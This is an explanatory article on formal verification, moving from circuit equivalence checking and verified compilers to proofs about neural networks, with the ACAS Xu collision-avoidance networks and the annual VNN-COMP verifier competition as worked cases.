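# Checking whether a trained neural network behaves as its specification says

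## What it means to prove that two systems behave the same

Formal verification uses mathematical proof, usually with a computer's help, to show that hardware or software behaves as intended on every input it could receive, whereas testing covers only the inputs that somebody tried. Chip designers use such proofs routinely, and since the late 2000s researchers have produced them for a working compiler and for the core of an operating system.

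Neural networks are harder to prove things about. Training sets the thousands to billions of numbers that determine a network's behaviour, and no engineer wrote down the rule those numbers carry out. People still want proofs about networks, especially where a wrong output could do serious harm. How much of the older proof methods applies to networks is an open question, and stating it precisely requires some terms from work on circuits and compilers.

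A proof about a system's behaviour needs a *specification*, a precise statement of what behaviour is allowed. This can be a table, a program, another network, or a condition such as "for inputs in this range, the output stays below 0.9". Two systems are *behaviourally equivalent* on a set of inputs if they give the same output, or outputs within a stated tolerance, on every input in the set. They may work quite differently inside. *Refinement* is a looser, one-way relation in which the specification allows everything the implementation does and may allow more. A *verifier* is a tool that tries either to prove that a property holds for every input in a set or to find a *counterexample*, an input on which the property fails.

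### Two circuits and one extra gate

The problem is clearest in chip design, where software rewrites an engineer's trusted "golden" design to make it smaller or faster, and someone has to confirm that the new design still computes the same function. The standard check joins the two designs into a single circuit called a *miter*, which gives both the same inputs. Each pair of corresponding outputs feeds an exclusive-or gate, which outputs 1 exactly when its two inputs differ. If there are several pairs, an OR gate combines the results. The miter's final output is therefore 1 whenever the designs disagree on any output, and the designs are equivalent if no input can make it 1. A SAT solver checks whether such an input exists. It takes a formula of true-or-false variables and either finds values that make it true or proves that none exist. *Miter-Aware LUT Mapping* (Zhu, Shi and colleagues,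 2026) describes this check and tries to speed it up.

Exclusive-or is a good small example. Circuit A computes (a or b) and not (a and b), which means at least one input is on, but not both. Circuit B computes (a and not b) or (not a and b), which means one input is on without the other. With only two inputs, a table can compare the circuits on every combination.

| a | b | Circuit A | Circuit B | Miter (A xor B) |
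|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The miter never outputs 1, so the circuits are equivalent. If a designer had forgotten the "and not (a and b)" in circuit A, the bottom row would read 1 for A, 0 for B and 1 for the miter, and the input a = b = 1 would be the counterexample. An engineer could then run the faulty circuit on that input and see the wrong output.

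Tables quickly become too large to check. A circuit that multiplies two 32-bit numbers has 64 input bits, so its table has about 18 quintillion rows. Solvers avoid the table by reasoning about the formula. In the example, "not (a and b)" is the same as "not a, or not b". Multiplying out (a or b) and (not a or not b) gives four terms, of which "a and not a" and "b and not b" are impossible. The remaining two terms make up circuit B, which shows that the circuits are equivalent without checking any rows.

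How well this works in practice depends heavily on how similar the two circuits are internally. *Datapath Combinational Equivalence Checking With Hybrid Sweeping Engines and Parallelization* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual method, SAT sweeping. The tool first runs random inputs through the miter and records which internal wires always carried matching values. It then tries to prove each candidate pair equal, working from the inputs towards the outputs, and merges the pairs that it proves. Merging shrinks the miter, so by the end there may be little left to prove.

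The method works poorly where the rewriting has scrambled the structure, or where the circuit contains long chains of exclusive-or gates, as arithmetic circuits do. Chen and colleagues report that modern SAT solvers could not prove in 12 hours that two 16-bit multipliers produce the same middle output bit. A form of exact simulation proved it in 4 minutes, but the memory it needs doubles with every added input bit. Zhu and colleagues redescribed the two halves so that matching parts lined up before the solver started, and this step alone cut runtime by 62.5%.

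Equivalence is easier to prove when two designs resemble each other, but small designs can be proved equivalent even when they don't. In *EquivFusion*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) proved that a bubble sort written in C++ is equivalent to a hardware module that sorts eight numbers with a different algorithm. They used the same tool to compare a PyTorch dot product with its implementation in logic gates. When they changed the C++ program to sort in descending order, the solver reported the mismatch.

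### Two programs run as one

Programs have loops and memory, and some never stop, so a fixed circuit cannot represent them in full. The software counterpart of the miter is the *product program*, a single program that performs the computations of both programs being compared. An ordinary verifier, built for one program at a time, can then try to prove that their results agree. *Relational Verification Using Product Programs* (Barthe, Crespo and Kunz, 2011) gives a general account of the construction.

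The simplest product program renames any shared variables and runs one program after the other. This is correct but often useless. *KestRel* (Dickerson, Mukherjee and Delaware, 2024) shows why with two payroll programs that loop through a list of employees and schedule a bonus for each. One program recalculates part of the bonus on every iteration, while the other calculates that part once before the loop. If the programs run one after the other, the verifier must work out everything each loop does to its list of payments before it can compare the lists, which amounts to proving both programs fully correct just to show that they agree. If the loops run in lockstep, employee by employee, the verifier only has to check that both call the scheduling routine with the same arguments at each step. What the routine does hardly matters, as long as the same arguments always give the same result.

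Compilers, which turn source code into code that a machine can run, raise the same question on a larger scale. Proving a compiler correct for every possible source program takes a lot of work, and any change to the compiler means redoing the proof. In *Translation Validation* (1998), Pnueli, Siegel and Singerman proposed checking each run of the compiler instead. An analyser compares the source program with the compiler's output and returns either a counterexample or a proof. A separate checker, simple enough for a person to inspect, confirms the proof.

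*LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean* (Liao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which language models write the difficult parts of proofs about optimisations in LLVM, a widely used compiler framework. The small core of the proof assistant Lean then checks each proof and rejects any that are wrong, so nobody has to trust the language model. The system proved all 74 valid optimisations correct and refuted 73 of the 74 faulty ones.

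The established LLVM validator, Alive2, needs no language model, but its guarantees are narrower. It checks one bit width at a time and follows loops for only a fixed number of iterations, so it can miss a bug that first appears in a later iteration. A proof about code with loops therefore holds only up to that limit.

### When the implementation may do less

Exact equivalence is often too strict a requirement, because a compiler can change a program's behaviour in ways nobody would call a fault. C leaves open the order in which a program evaluates some expressions, and the compiler picks one order, so the compiled program has fewer possible behaviours than the source. A compiler may also remove a division by zero whose result the program never uses, which prevents the crash it would have caused.

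Leroy, in *Formal verification of a realistic compiler*, therefore settles on a one-way condition for CompCert, a C compiler that comes with a machine-checked proof. Write S for the source program, C for the compiled code, and C ⇓ B for "C can run with observable behaviour B". The condition is:

S is safe ⟹ for every B, (C ⇓ B ⟹ S ⇓ B)

The CompCert compiler has a proof that if the source program cannot go wrong, every behaviour of the compiled code is one that the source program allowed. If every behaviour of the source meets some requirement, then every behaviour of the compiled code meets it too, so one proof about the compiler replaces a fresh proof for each requirement. According to the current CompCert manual, about 90% of the compiler's algorithms are proved correct, across 15 passes with a proof for each. The proofs do not cover the assembler and linker. The manual also quotes a random-testing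 project that had found wrong-code errors in every other compiler it tested, but by early 2011 had found none in CompCert after about six processor-years of testing.

The proof of seL4 has the same form. seL4 is an operating-system kernel, the part of the system with unrestricted access to the hardware, and has 8,700 lines of C. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) proved in *seL4* that the C code refines an abstract specification, meaning that the specification permits everything the code does. For example, the abstract specification lets the scheduler run any thread that is ready, or none. A more detailed specification sets a priority scheme, which the C code implements. The code and the abstract specification are not equivalent, because the specification also permits schedules that the code never produces.

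To prove refinement, Klein and colleagues define a relation between states of the code and states of the specification. They then show that for every step the code can take from a related pair of states, the specification has a matching step that leads to another related pair. If the code and the specification start in related states, the specification therefore allows everything the code can do.

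Refinement preserves requirements on individual runs, but it can lose requirements that compare one run with another, including security requirements such as confidentiality. Suppose a specification allows the output 0 or 1 whatever the password is. A program that outputs the first bit of the password refines this specification but leaks part of the password. Confidentiality for seL4 therefore required a further proof, which the company Proofcraft has now completed for 64-bit Arm processors, according to *seL4 security proofs now complete on AArch64*.

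Every proof of this kind also rests on assumptions. The 2009 result assumed that the hardware, the assembly code, the C compiler and about 1,200 lines of start-up code were correct. Heiser (2026) considers the compiler a real concern because C is ambiguous in places and a compiler may not interpret it as the proof assumes. The specification may also be wrong, and formal proofs "prove exactly what you have stated, not necessarily what you mean", according to *The Proof*, a page by Trustworthy Systems, the group behind seL4.

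### Sound and complete

A verifier is *sound* if it never reports a false property as proved. It is *complete* if, given enough time, it always either proves the property or finds a counterexample. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, because a tool that returns "don't know" for every property is sound. Leroy similarly notes that a compiler that rejects every source program meets the definition of a verified compiler, even though it is useless.

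No algorithm can always decide whether two programs behave the same, so a sound validator must sometimes fail to verify a correct translation. Circuits without memory have finitely many possible inputs, so a SAT solver is both sound and complete for them if it has enough time. The time needed can be impractically long, as with the 16-bit multipliers.

### What changes with a neural network

Most of the work on verifying networks concerns *ReLU networks*. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the values in the layer before it, adds a constant, and applies the function max(0, z), the "rectified linear unit", which turns negative numbers into 0 and leaves the rest alone. The output layer usually skips that last operation. Eleftheriadis, Kekatos and colleagues (2022), in *On Neural Network Equivalence Checking using SMT Solvers*, give a tiny example whose two inputs, x₁ and x₂, lie between 0 and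 1. Leaving out its second output, it reads:

z₁ = −2x₁ + x₂ + 1 and z₂ = x₁ + 2x₂ + 1

h₁ = max(0, z₁) and h₂ = max(0, z₂)

y = 2h₁ − h₂ + 2

Suppose the specification requires y to be at most 4. Since z₂ is always at least 1, h₂ always equals z₂. If z₁ is at least 0, then y = 3 − 5x₁. If z₁ is negative, then y = 1 − x₁ − 2x₂. y is at most 3 in both cases, so the property holds for all of the infinitely many inputs.

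Every ReLU network divides its inputs into regions on which it is linear, and a verifier that checks all of them is complete. But there can be too many regions to check. Each neuron can be on or off, so 300 neurons have up to 2³⁰⁰ patterns, roughly 2 followed by 90 zeros.

A faster verifier might track only each neuron's range. Here h₁ lies between 0 and 2, and h₂ between 1 and 4, so y is at most 2 × 2 − 1 + 2 = 5. The bound is correct and the method is sound, but the bound is too loose to prove that y stays below 4. The apparent counterexample, h₁ = 2 and h₂ = 1, is *spurious* because h₁ = 2 requires x₂ = 1, while h₂ = 1 requires x₂ = 0. Much of the skill in network verification is in getting tighter bounds than these without checking every case.

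A miter can also be built for neural networks. Eleftheriadis and colleagues write two networks as formulas over the same inputs and add the condition that their outputs differ, or differ by at least a chosen tolerance. They then use an SMT solver, which extends SAT solving to arithmetic, to look for a solution. If none exists, the networks are equivalent. The encoding did not scale to the network sizes common for MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits and a small problem in machine learning.

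Neural networks lack much of what makes the check practical for circuits. Their inputs are real numbers, so no finite table can list them all, even in principle, and a proof in exact arithmetic doesn't account for rounding on an actual processor. A trained network also doesn't normally share any internal structure with its specification. SAT sweeping needs pairs of wires that carry the same value, and lockstep execution needs loops that correspond, but a network trained to imitate a table has no neuron that stands for a particular row.

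Often there is no specification. Nobody has a formula over pixels for "this photograph contains a pedestrian", for example, which is largely why people train networks for such tasks. People can still prove that the network meets partial conditions, or compare it with another system that they have reason to trust.

### Arguing through a simpler stand-in

That other system may be a *surrogate*: a simpler program, decision tree or smaller network extracted from the original to stand in for it. The hope is to prove things about the surrogate and transfer them. Call the network f, the surrogate g, and the set of inputs of interest X. Suppose that g stays within ε of f everywhere on X, and that g keeps below the required limit c with ε to spare:

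|f(x) − g(x)| ≤ ε for every x in X

g(x) ≤ c − ε for every x in X

If the network's output f(x) exceeds the surrogate's output g(x) by at most ε for every input x in X, and g(x) + ε ≤ c for all of these inputs, then f(x) ≤ c and the network meets the limit c. For example, if g never exceeds 0.7 and ε is 0.2, f never exceeds 0.9. These figures would not prove that the network meets a limit of 0.85. It might still do so, but the proof would need a closer surrogate or a smaller upper bound on g.

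Suppose that the output is a choice between options, and that g scores each option within ε of the score given by the network f. The network may score g's highest-scoring option ε lower than g does and the runner-up ε higher, so f is certain to make the same choice only where g's highest-scoring option leads by more than 2ε.

Both inequalities need proof. A verifier may prove the bound on g in seconds, because g is simple. The bound on the distance between f and g is harder to prove because it involves the full network at every point of X, so the difficulty of verifying f now lies in establishing ε. A simpler surrogate is easier to check but usually differs more from the network, which raises ε and uses up the margin. The effort is most worthwhile when one proved ε serves many different requirements, much as one proof about a compiler serves every program it compiles.

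In practice, people often measure how closely the surrogate g matches the network f on samples and report a *fidelity*, such as 99% agreement. That figure cannot replace ε, because g may match f on a million sampled inputs while f outputs 5 at an input nobody sampled. A proof that g stays below 0.7 would not bound f at that input.

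## A network trained to replace an aircraft collision-avoidance table

Airborne Collision Avoidance System Xu (ACAS Xu) advises a drone when to turn to avoid another aircraft. Engineers first computed its behaviour as a huge table, and researchers later trained neural networks to imitate the table in less memory. The table serves as a specification, so anyone can look up what the networks ought to do. Few other networks have such a complete specification.

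### The table and the 45 networks

The table describes an encounter with seven numbers: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), its direction, its heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. For each combination, it scores five advisories: "clear of conflict" (no turn is needed), weak left turn, strong left turn, weak right turn, and strong right turn. The system issues the advisory with the best score.

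Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, worked with a table of 120 million combinations and 600 million scores. The table took up over 2 gigabytes, and they wanted to shrink it to less than 120 megabytes so that it could run on older certified avionics. A single network with about 600,000 parameters needed 2.4 megabytes. It chose a different advisory from the table at 2.02% of the table's points.

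The table's best and second-best scores are often close, so a small error in a score can change the advisory. Julian and colleagues therefore trained the network with a heavier penalty for errors that lowered the best advisory's score or raised another's. This increased the share of the table's turn advisories that the network reproduced from 72–74% with ordinary training to 90–94%.

The single network was 50 times slower than the table, so the developers replaced it with 45 small ones. There is one network for each combination of one of five previous advisories and one of nine values of the time to lost vertical separation, and only one runs at a time. Each network takes the other five numbers as inputs and returns five scores. In the version that verification researchers use, each network has 300 hidden ReLU neurons, in six layers of 50.

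A difference between a network and the table isn't always a fault in the network. In 10 million simulated encounters, the final networks had a near mid-air collision rate of 1.451 in 10,000, against 1.472 for the table, although they reversed the direction of a turn slightly more often. The researchers think the networks' rate was lower because they smooth out the table's jumps from one grid point to the next.

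### How Reluplex searches for a counterexample

Simulations can't show that a network never gives a dangerous advisory. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) introduced a verifier for networks about ten times larger than earlier tools could handle. Like the equivalence check by Eleftheriadis and colleagues, the verifier searches for a solution to a set of constraints. These are the network's equations, the limits on its inputs, and the negation of what the property requires of the outputs, so any solution is a counterexample to the property.

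Without ReLUs, all the constraints would be linear, and the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear problems, could solve them efficiently. Each ReLU, with input z and output h, adds a choice between two cases:

z ≥ 0 and h = z, or z ≤ 0 and h = 0

Once a case is chosen for every neuron, the problem is linear again. But each additional neuron doubles the number of combinations, so trying them all is practical only for very small networks.

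Reluplex puts off these choices for as long as it can. It allows some equations and ReLUs to be temporarily wrong and repairs them one at a time. Katz and colleagues show this on a network with one input x, two hidden neurons and one output y:

z₁ = x and z₂ = −x

h₁ = max(0, z₁) and h₂ = max(0, z₂)

y = h₁ + h₂

Suppose the question is whether some x between 0 and 1 gives a y between 0.5 and 1. Reluplex starts with every value at 0 and proceeds roughly as follows:

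1. The output y is too small, so raise it to 0.5.
2. Now y no longer equals h₁ + h₂, so raise h₁ to 0.5.
3. Now h₁ no longer equals max(0, z₁), so raise z₁ to 0.5.
4. Now z₁ no longer equals x, so raise x to 0.5.
5. Now z₂ no longer equals −x, so lower z₂ to −0.5. Its ReLU output h₂ is still correctly 0, and everything holds.

The answer is x = 0.5, and Reluplex found it without splitting either neuron into cases. It splits a neuron only after repairing it five times. It also keeps tightening the limits on every value. If those limits show that z must be positive, that neuron is always on and needs no split. Katz and colleagues often found that after splitting about 10% of the neurons, the limits determined whether each of the others was on or off.

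Katz and colleagues compared Reluplex with five general-purpose solvers on eight simple problems about the ACAS Xu networks, with a limit of four hours each. Reluplex solved all eight, the slowest in 93 seconds, while the best of the others solved three. Reluplex is fast partly because it uses rounded arithmetic. It monitors the accumulated rounding error, but Katz and colleagues acknowledge that this does not guarantee soundness. Its successor, Marabou, also handles other piecewise linear operations, such as taking the maximum of several values.

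### Why verification is hard in general

Katz and colleagues also argued that verifying a ReLU network is NP-complete. A computer can quickly confirm a "yes" answer to an NP-complete problem when given the right hint, but no known algorithm finds the answer quickly in every case. A fast algorithm for one NP-complete problem would give fast algorithms for all of them, including the SAT problems used in circuit checking.

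Their argument turns a SAT problem into a network. The formula is a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c", all of which must be true at once. Each variable becomes an input, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and "not c" becomes 1 − c. For a clause with parts q₁, q₂ and q₃, one ReLU computes:

1 − max(0, 1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃)

The result for each clause is 1 if at least one of its parts is true and 0 if none is. The network's output is the sum of these results, so with n clauses it can reach n only if some choice satisfies them all. A verifier that could always decide quickly whether the output can reach n would also solve SAT quickly.

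But a network's inputs can be fractions, so the proof has to exclude values between 0 and 1. Sälzer and Lange found in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) that the neurons Katz and colleagues had added for this purpose did not exclude any of them. Their replacement computes max(0, ½ − x) + max(0, x − ½) − ½, which is 0 only when x is 0 or 1.

Sälzer and Lange also corrected the other half of the proof, which concerns the hint. Katz and colleagues had used the input itself as the hint, but had not shown that it can always be written briefly enough to check quickly. Sälzer and Lange instead use a list of which ReLUs are on and which are off, which leaves only a linear problem to solve. Verification therefore takes polynomial time if the number of ReLUs is bounded, but without a bound it is NP-hard even for networks with a single hidden layer.

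These results concern the worst case. Reluplex needed only 52,080 splits to prove one property of 42 ACAS Xu networks.

### Ten properties and the table behind them

That was property 3 of the ten that Katz and colleagues tested. It requires the network not to advise "clear of conflict" when an intruder is close, straight ahead and flying towards the drone. In the inequalities, ρ is the distance in feet, θ is the intruder's direction and ψ its heading, both in radians relative to the drone's heading, and the speeds are in feet per second. The networks give the best advisory the lowest score.

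1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v_own ≥ 980, v_int ≥ 960

⟹ score(clear of conflict) > the lowest other score

Reluplex proved this for all 42 networks in 28,156 seconds, or about 11 minutes per network.

Property 8 applies to one network, the one used when the vertical separation is large and the previous advisory was a weak left turn. If the intruder is behind the drone and flying in nearly the same direction, the network should advise either "clear of conflict" or another weak left turn.

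0 ≤ ρ ≤ 60,760, −π ≤ θ ≤ −0.75π, −0.1 ≤ ψ ≤ 0.1, 600 ≤ v_own ≤ 1200, 600 ≤ v_int ≤ 1200

⟹ score(clear of conflict) or score(weak left) is the lowest

After about 11 hours, Reluplex found a counterexample. The network's advisory also disagreed with the table, and Katz and colleagues planned to retrain it.

They proved six of the ten properties on every network they tested. For Property 1, the proofs succeeded on 41 networks, taking about 110 hours of computing in total, and the checks timed out on four others. Verifiers have become much faster since then, and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) allowed 116 seconds for each of the 186 ACAS Xu checks.

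Each property describes only a small part of what the table specifies. Property 3 covers about one forty-millionth of a network's input range by volume, and within that region it requires a turn but doesn't specify which one. Property 7 covers the whole input range of one network but only rules out strong turns. Reluplex ran out of time when checking it.

The properties are also less authoritative than the table. Property 2 requires that "clear of conflict" never has the worst score when the intruder is distant and much slower. It failed on 35 of the 36 networks, but Katz and colleagues judged this acceptable because the networks tend to repeat their previous advisory. For property 8, they planned to change the network instead.

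### Comparing the network with the table directly

The table has finitely many points, so a program can run the network at each one and compare the advisories without a verifier. Boniol, Brunel and colleagues did this for five of the 45 networks in *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026). The networks agreed with the table at 92–99% of points where it gives "clear of conflict", but at only 57–70% of points where it calls for a turn. The table calls for no turn at most points, so an overall average would hide much of this difference.

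Those figures are far worse than the ones Julian and colleagues reported, perhaps partly because the tables differed. Boniol and colleagues used five tables of nearly 90 million points each, while the earlier table had 120 million points in total.

They also shrank the tables without changing any advisory, by converting each one to a *binary decision diagram*. This is a flowchart of yes-or-no questions about the bits of the input, in which identical parts appear only once. Each 944-megabyte table became a diagram of 1.8 to 2.8 megabytes, and the researchers checked the resulting code against every table entry. The five diagrams together take about 12 megabytes, well under the limit that motivated the networks. However, the diagrams store only the best-scoring advisory for each input, and the system needs the scores of all the advisories when it has to avoid several intruders at once.

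Boniol and colleagues used the diagrams to check Katz's properties on the table itself, and several failed. They see this as a conflict between the table's behaviour and properties proved for the networks, but the evidence for that is weaker than it looks. Properties 1 and 2 are about scores, which the diagrams don't contain, so Boniol's team must have tested restated versions. Property 5 fails only after a previous right turn and property 7 only after a previous weak turn, and Katz's team tested neither case. In the cases Katz's team did test, properties 3 to 10 all hold at the table's points. Since the table satisfies property 8 in those cases, the network's failure to satisfy it looks like an error in copying the table.

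None of this covers inputs between the table's points, where the original system uses the nearest point. To match that rule everywhere, a network would have to change its advisory exactly halfway between points, and there is little reason to want that. Damour, de Grancey and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, chose a looser rule. They divided the input space into boxes whose corners are table points, and required for each box that:

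advisories the network can give in the box ⊆ advisories the table gives for the box

If the table gives "weak left" at some corners of a box and "strong left" at the others, the network may give either advisory anywhere inside the box, but no other. A network that follows this rule refines the table, since the table allows everything the network does. In 87% of the boxes, the table gives the same advisory at every corner, so the network must give that advisory throughout the box.

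The full input space has about 37 billion boxes. Damour and colleagues reduced this to 304,000 by fixing both speeds and considering only aircraft with no vertical separation. A fast verifier that tracks limits through the layers handled the easy boxes in about 15 minutes, and slower tools, including Reluplex, took another 48 to 63 hours on the rest. Where a box failed, the drone would use a stored piece of the table instead of the network. The list of failed boxes took up 974 kilobytes for the original networks, or roughly 40,000 boxes at 24 bytes each. For networks that Damour and colleagues trained to fit the table more closely, it took up about 4 kilobytes, or some 170 boxes.

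The combined system therefore stays within the table's advisories at the chosen speeds. Damour and colleagues say these speeds are the worst case "most of the time", so the other speeds remain unproved. Covering them also takes more memory. Boniol and colleagues cite a later estimate of about 65 megabytes for the networks and stored table pieces with only one of the table's parameters fixed.

### Checking the aircraft and network together

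A network could match the table perfectly and still let aircraft collide, because neither the ten properties nor the comparison with the table covers what happens after an advisory. The drone turns, the positions change, and a second later the network gives another advisory. *Closed-loop* verification checks this whole cycle.

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, attempted this check for the full range of speeds and directions. They assumed perfect sensors, a drone that obeys every advisory at once, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed, all of which make the system's task easier. They also rounded the aircraft's positions, speeds and headings before passing them to the network. Rounding makes the network something like a table again, with finitely many inputs to check and no others between them.

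Their method starts from collisions and works backwards. They divided all possible near mid-air collisions, in which the aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally with no vertical separation, into 1,267,200 groups. For each group, the program computes where the aircraft could have been one second earlier and runs the network there to see whether it would have given the advisory that led to the collision. It discards the states where the network would have given a different advisory and repeats the step from those that remain. If no states remain, that group of collisions can't happen. If the program reaches a state where the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, beyond the system's range, it has found an encounter that starts normally and ends in a near collision.

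In less than a minute, the check found an encounter in which the aircraft nearly collided. When Bak and Tran replayed such encounters on the original networks without rounding, the aircraft still nearly collided. In one case, the drone was already moving out of the intruder's path when the network turned it back. Bak and Tran did not check the table in the same way, so some of these failures may have come from the table.

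They also proved that the rounded system is safe if the drone flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The proof covered 3.7 million cases and took 32 minutes. It does not apply to the original networks, because the rounding changes their inputs. The original networks failed at 964 feet per second. Random simulation would probably have missed this failure, since in 150 million simulated encounters of the same kind, with changing vertical separation, no failure involved a drone faster than 343 feet per second.

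Closed-loop proofs exist for simpler systems related to ACAS Xu. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) verified two research systems, one that advises turns and another, VerticalCAS, that advises climbs and descents. VerticalCAS is now a benchmark in an annual comparison of tools for verifying networks that control machines. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest round, which tested four tools on the same 12 benchmarks as in 2025.

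In VerticalCAS, nine small networks must keep the drone out of a near collision for ten seconds. The tool CORA settled eight versions of the problem, each in under a quarter of a second. When the pilot always chose the middle of the allowed accelerations, CORA proved two of the four starting climb rates safe and found violations for the other two. When the pilot always chose the worst acceleration, only one was safe. These problems are much narrower than Bak and Tran's because the starting altitude difference varies by only four feet. None of the 12 benchmarks is the full ACAS Xu system.

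## What the annual verifier competition shows about scale

The ACAS Xu networks have only about 13,000 parameters each. The best record of how verifiers perform on larger networks is the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP), held every year since 2020. Some researchers submit networks with properties to check, others submit verifiers, and the organisers run the verifiers on rented machines of equal cost. The leading verifiers use much the same method, which is to compute bounds on every neuron's value and, where those bounds are too loose, split the problem into smaller ones.

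### Limits on every neuron

*Bound propagation* computes, layer by layer, limits that every neuron's value must respect for all inputs in a set. The simplest limits are intervals. Take the small network on which Katz and colleagues demonstrated Reluplex, with x between −1 and 1:

y = max(0, x) + max(0, −x)

Each neuron outputs a value between 0 and 1, so the interval for y runs from 0 to 2. But y is the absolute value of x, which never exceeds 1. As in the earlier example, the interval is too wide because the two neurons never reach their highest values at the same time.

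Splitting the input range at x = 0 fixes this. For x between 0 and 1, the second neuron always outputs 0, so y lies between 0 and 1. The other half gives the same result. Splitting works well with a handful of inputs, but a small colour image has 3,072 of them, and halving the range of each one would produce 2³⁰⁷² boxes.

CROWN, a method from 2018, gets tighter limits by recording how each neuron depends on the input. It encloses each ReLU between two straight lines. If a neuron's input z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, then for any slope α from 0 to 1:

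αz ≤ max(0, z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

In the example, l is −1 and u is 1 for both neurons, so the upper lines are (x + 1)/2 and (−x + 1)/2. When CROWN adds them, the x terms cancel, leaving y ≤ 1. This bound is exact and needed no splitting. In a deeper network, CROWN works backwards from the output, replacing each layer with its lines until only the inputs remain. Most of this is matrix multiplication, which graphics processors (GPUs) do quickly.

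The slope of each lower line can be chosen. With slope 1 for the first neuron and 0 for the second, the bound is y ≥ x, which allows y as low as −1. With equal slopes, the bound is y ≥ 0, which is exact. A later version, α-CROWN, improves the bound by adjusting the slopes step by step, much as training adjusts a network's weights. Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a correct bound, so the result is still sound if the adjustment stops early, though it is less precise.

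### Splitting neurons and adding cuts

For some networks, even the best lines are too loose. Again with x between −1 and 1, consider:

a = max(0, x) and b = max(0, x − ½)

y = a − 2b

The output is 0 for negative x, rises to ½ at x = ½, and falls back to 0 at x = 1. Suppose the property to prove is y ≤ 0.6. Interval bounds give y ≤ 1, and linear bounds with the best possible slope give y ≤ 0.75, so neither is tight enough to prove it.

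*Branch and bound* splits the problem into two cases, with a neuron either on or off. If the first neuron is off, x is at most 0, both neurons output 0, and so does the network. If it is on, a equals x exactly, and the lines now give y ≤ ½. Both cases satisfy the property, so one split completes the proof. If a case is still unsettled, the verifier splits another neuron. This method is complete for ReLU networks in exact arithmetic.

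In this example, "the first neuron is on" restricts x to a shorter range. In a large network, it is a condition on a weighted sum of many inputs. β-CROWN adds each such condition to the bound with an adjustable weight, β, so it can use the same fast GPU operations for the smaller problems, without a separate linear solver.

A *cutting plane* can sometimes make a split unnecessary. This is an extra inequality that holds for every real input but excludes some of the impossible combinations that the lines allow. One that works here is:

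3a ≤ x + 1 + 2b

Adding this inequality lowers the bound on y from 0.75 to 0.5 without any split. The verifier α,β-CROWN combines all these techniques. It also derives cutting planes from cases it has already ruled out, so it doesn't have to repeat the same work elsewhere in the search.

### How the competition scores verifiers

The 2025 competition had 16 benchmarks in its regular track and 9 in its extended track (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). A benchmark is a set of related problems, each with a network, a property and a time limit. The regular track contains the benchmarks that at least half of the participating teams voted for.

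A verifier earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, loses 150 for a wrong answer, and gets nothing if it runs out of time. The organisers then rescale the points so that the best verifier on each benchmark scores 100.

In 2025, α,β-CROWN came first with 1,566.9 points out of 1,600, followed by NeuralSAT with 1,430.2 and PyRAT with 1,228.4. NeuralSAT organises its splits like a SAT solver and, after each dead end, records which combinations of neuron states to avoid. PyRAT uses shapes called zonotopes, which record how neurons depend on the same inputs.

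### Network size and the size of the region

The table gives the share of problems that α,β-CROWN settled each year, by proof or counterexample. The figures come from Kaulen and colleagues and from *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The benchmarks appear in order of the size of their largest network.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Property | 2025 | 2026 |
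|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSNC-ReLU | 275 | 6 | A drone controller is stable | 100% | 100% |
| cersyve | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | A safety condition holds in every state | 100% | 100% |
| safeNLP | 4,000 | 30 | A sentence keeps its class when reworded | 100% | 100% |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | The ten properties | 100% | 100% |
| ViT | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | An image keeps its class when every pixel value shifts by up to 1/255 | 62.5% | 61.5% |
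| LinearizeNN | 203,000 | 4 | A controller stays close to a linear model | 100% | 100% |
| TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 | An image keeps its class under small pixel changes | 87.5% | 88.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | An image keeps its class under small pixel changes | 64.5% | 80.0% |
| MetaRoom | 0.5–7.4 million | 5,376 | An object keeps its class when the camera moves slightly | 99.0% | 99.0% |
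| TLL | 17,000–67 million | 2 | The output stays on one side of a limit | 100% | 100% |
| cGAN | 0.5–68 million | 5 | A generated image shows a vehicle at the requested distance | 100% | 95.2% |
| VGG-16 | 138 million | 150,528 | An image keeps its class when one or more pixels change | 100% | 100% |

A network's number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. VGG-16, an image classifier, has about 1,800 times as many parameters as the larger of the two vision transformers in the ViT benchmark, but α,β-CROWN settled all 18 VGG-16 problems and only about three-fifths of the 200 transformer problems. Some of the VGG-16 problems allow only one pixel to change. The transformers have only two or three layers, but they contain operations that are harder to bound than ReLUs.

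The proofs for the large image networks cover only tiny regions around particular images. In the ViT problems, each of the 3,072 pixel values can vary over 2/255 of its range, so each proof covers roughly one part in 10⁶⁴⁶⁸ of the possible inputs. By comparison, even the narrow third property of ACAS Xu covers one forty-millionth of the input range. A proof for one image also does not establish anything about the next image. In MetaRoom, the camera movements can be as small as a hundredth of a millimetre.

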